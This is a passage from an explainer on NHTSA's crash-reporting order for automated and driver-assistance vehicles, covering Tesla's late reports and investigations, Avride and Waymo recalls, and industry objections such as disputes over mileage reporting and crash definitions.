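The same problem affects fatal crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports on a redacted filing about a crash that killed a man in New Jersey. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more cases in the November data. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which still requires a driver to watch the road. The term "engaged" covers the 30 seconds before impact and even a failed attempt to switch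 the system on, so it doesn't prove that either system was driving at the moment of impact. The written account could show whether one was, and sometimes the answer would favour Tesla.

### The investigation into Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's crash reporting (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. It sent many of these reports in a single batch and others one at a time (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

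In October NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than 100 suspect reports. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) required the company to state when it first learned of each crash, list every relevant system outage since August 2021, and explain how it handled complaints that its own data didn't support. Tesla also had to explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in a newspaper. Tesla's answers were due by 21 November.

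The investigation was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (2026). No finding or penalty is publicly known. More than a year after the investigation began, outsiders still can't tell whether Tesla broke the order or didn't know about the crashes.

That question could be worth a lot of money. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, which was 212 days later. If it had known about the crash from the start, the highest possible penalty at the current rate would be close to:

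212 × $27,874 ≈ $5.9 million

About 24 reports that late would reach the maximum penalty for a related series. But if Tesla learned of the crash only in late June, it may have reported on time and may owe nothing. A company can therefore benefit from learning of incidents late, as it can under the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice.

The delay may also have affected safety. The fatal crash involved FSD in poor visibility. Tesla began to develop an update to the system that detects poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Tesla might have started sooner if its engineers had learned of the crash sooner.

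### Investigations, recalls and research

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD handles poor visibility because of four crashes reported under the general order. It had found nine incidents by March 2026, when it moved the investigation to a more serious stage. FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

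According to the Associated Press, Tesla said that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is more cautious in its summary, writing that the update "may have affected" three. The agency also thinks it may have missed some crashes, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept the company from identifying them consistently.

The case of Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, went faster. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for slow ones. Avride said its cars were crashing less often per mile than before. In August it recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could make them change lanes without enough room.

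Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Repeated collisions of this kind suggest a software fault rather than chance, and they are easier to spot when companies report crashes on a common form.

The order doesn't require companies to report dangerous behaviour that hasn't caused a crash. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo reported no collisions, so it had nothing to file under the order. It recalled its software in December 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo's fix was supposedly in place. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles.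 The agency has refused to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies, and relies instead on complaints and news reports.

Researchers outside the government also use the data. Matthew Raifman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to build a public dashboard of California crashes. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a study that compared crash rates across cities. The data may also be useful for new regulations, since the Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

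### Industry objections

Before the first data release, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main association, said in *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* that it strongly supported greater transparency. The industry has objected mostly to the details. The 2025 amendment largely dealt with the complaint about duplicate reports. NHTSA rejected the Alliance's request for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, noting that companies can update a report later.

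NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, split between engineers, managers and a lawyer. Some commenters thought this was too low. The agency agreed that some crashes are complicated but kept the figure as an average. Even if a report took several times longer, that would be a modest amount of time to spend investigating a crash that put someone in hospital.

Others object that the order counts crashes the company couldn't have prevented. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, complains that "crash" is a loaded term that includes collisions with a stationary vehicle. The totals can mislead the public, since 82 of the 186 crashes that Waymo reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 happened while its car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times. But a robotaxi can cause a crash by stopping in the wrong place. If companies could leave out crashes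 that weren't their fault, they would be deciding for themselves who was at fault, so NHTSA was right to keep the broad definition.

It is fair to complain that the crash reports lead to misleading comparisons between companies, and the best remedy would be to publish mileage alongside the crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA refused to collect mileage. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can get the mileage during an investigation. People still compare the companies, using whatever mileage the companies choose to release.

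The extra work would be small for robotaxi companies, which know how far their cars drive. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the total would be:

67 × 12 × 2 = 1,608 hours a year

That would add about 8 per cent to the current burden, much less than the 39 per cent that the agency has just cut. Mileage for driver assistance would be harder to collect, because many privately owned cars don't send the manufacturer data on when the system is on.

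Some commenters wanted independent checks of the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. These sources make it harder to hide a crash on a public road than an incident inside an AI company's test environment. They are less useful for checking whether driver assistance was on, because the best evidence is usually in the manufacturer's own data.
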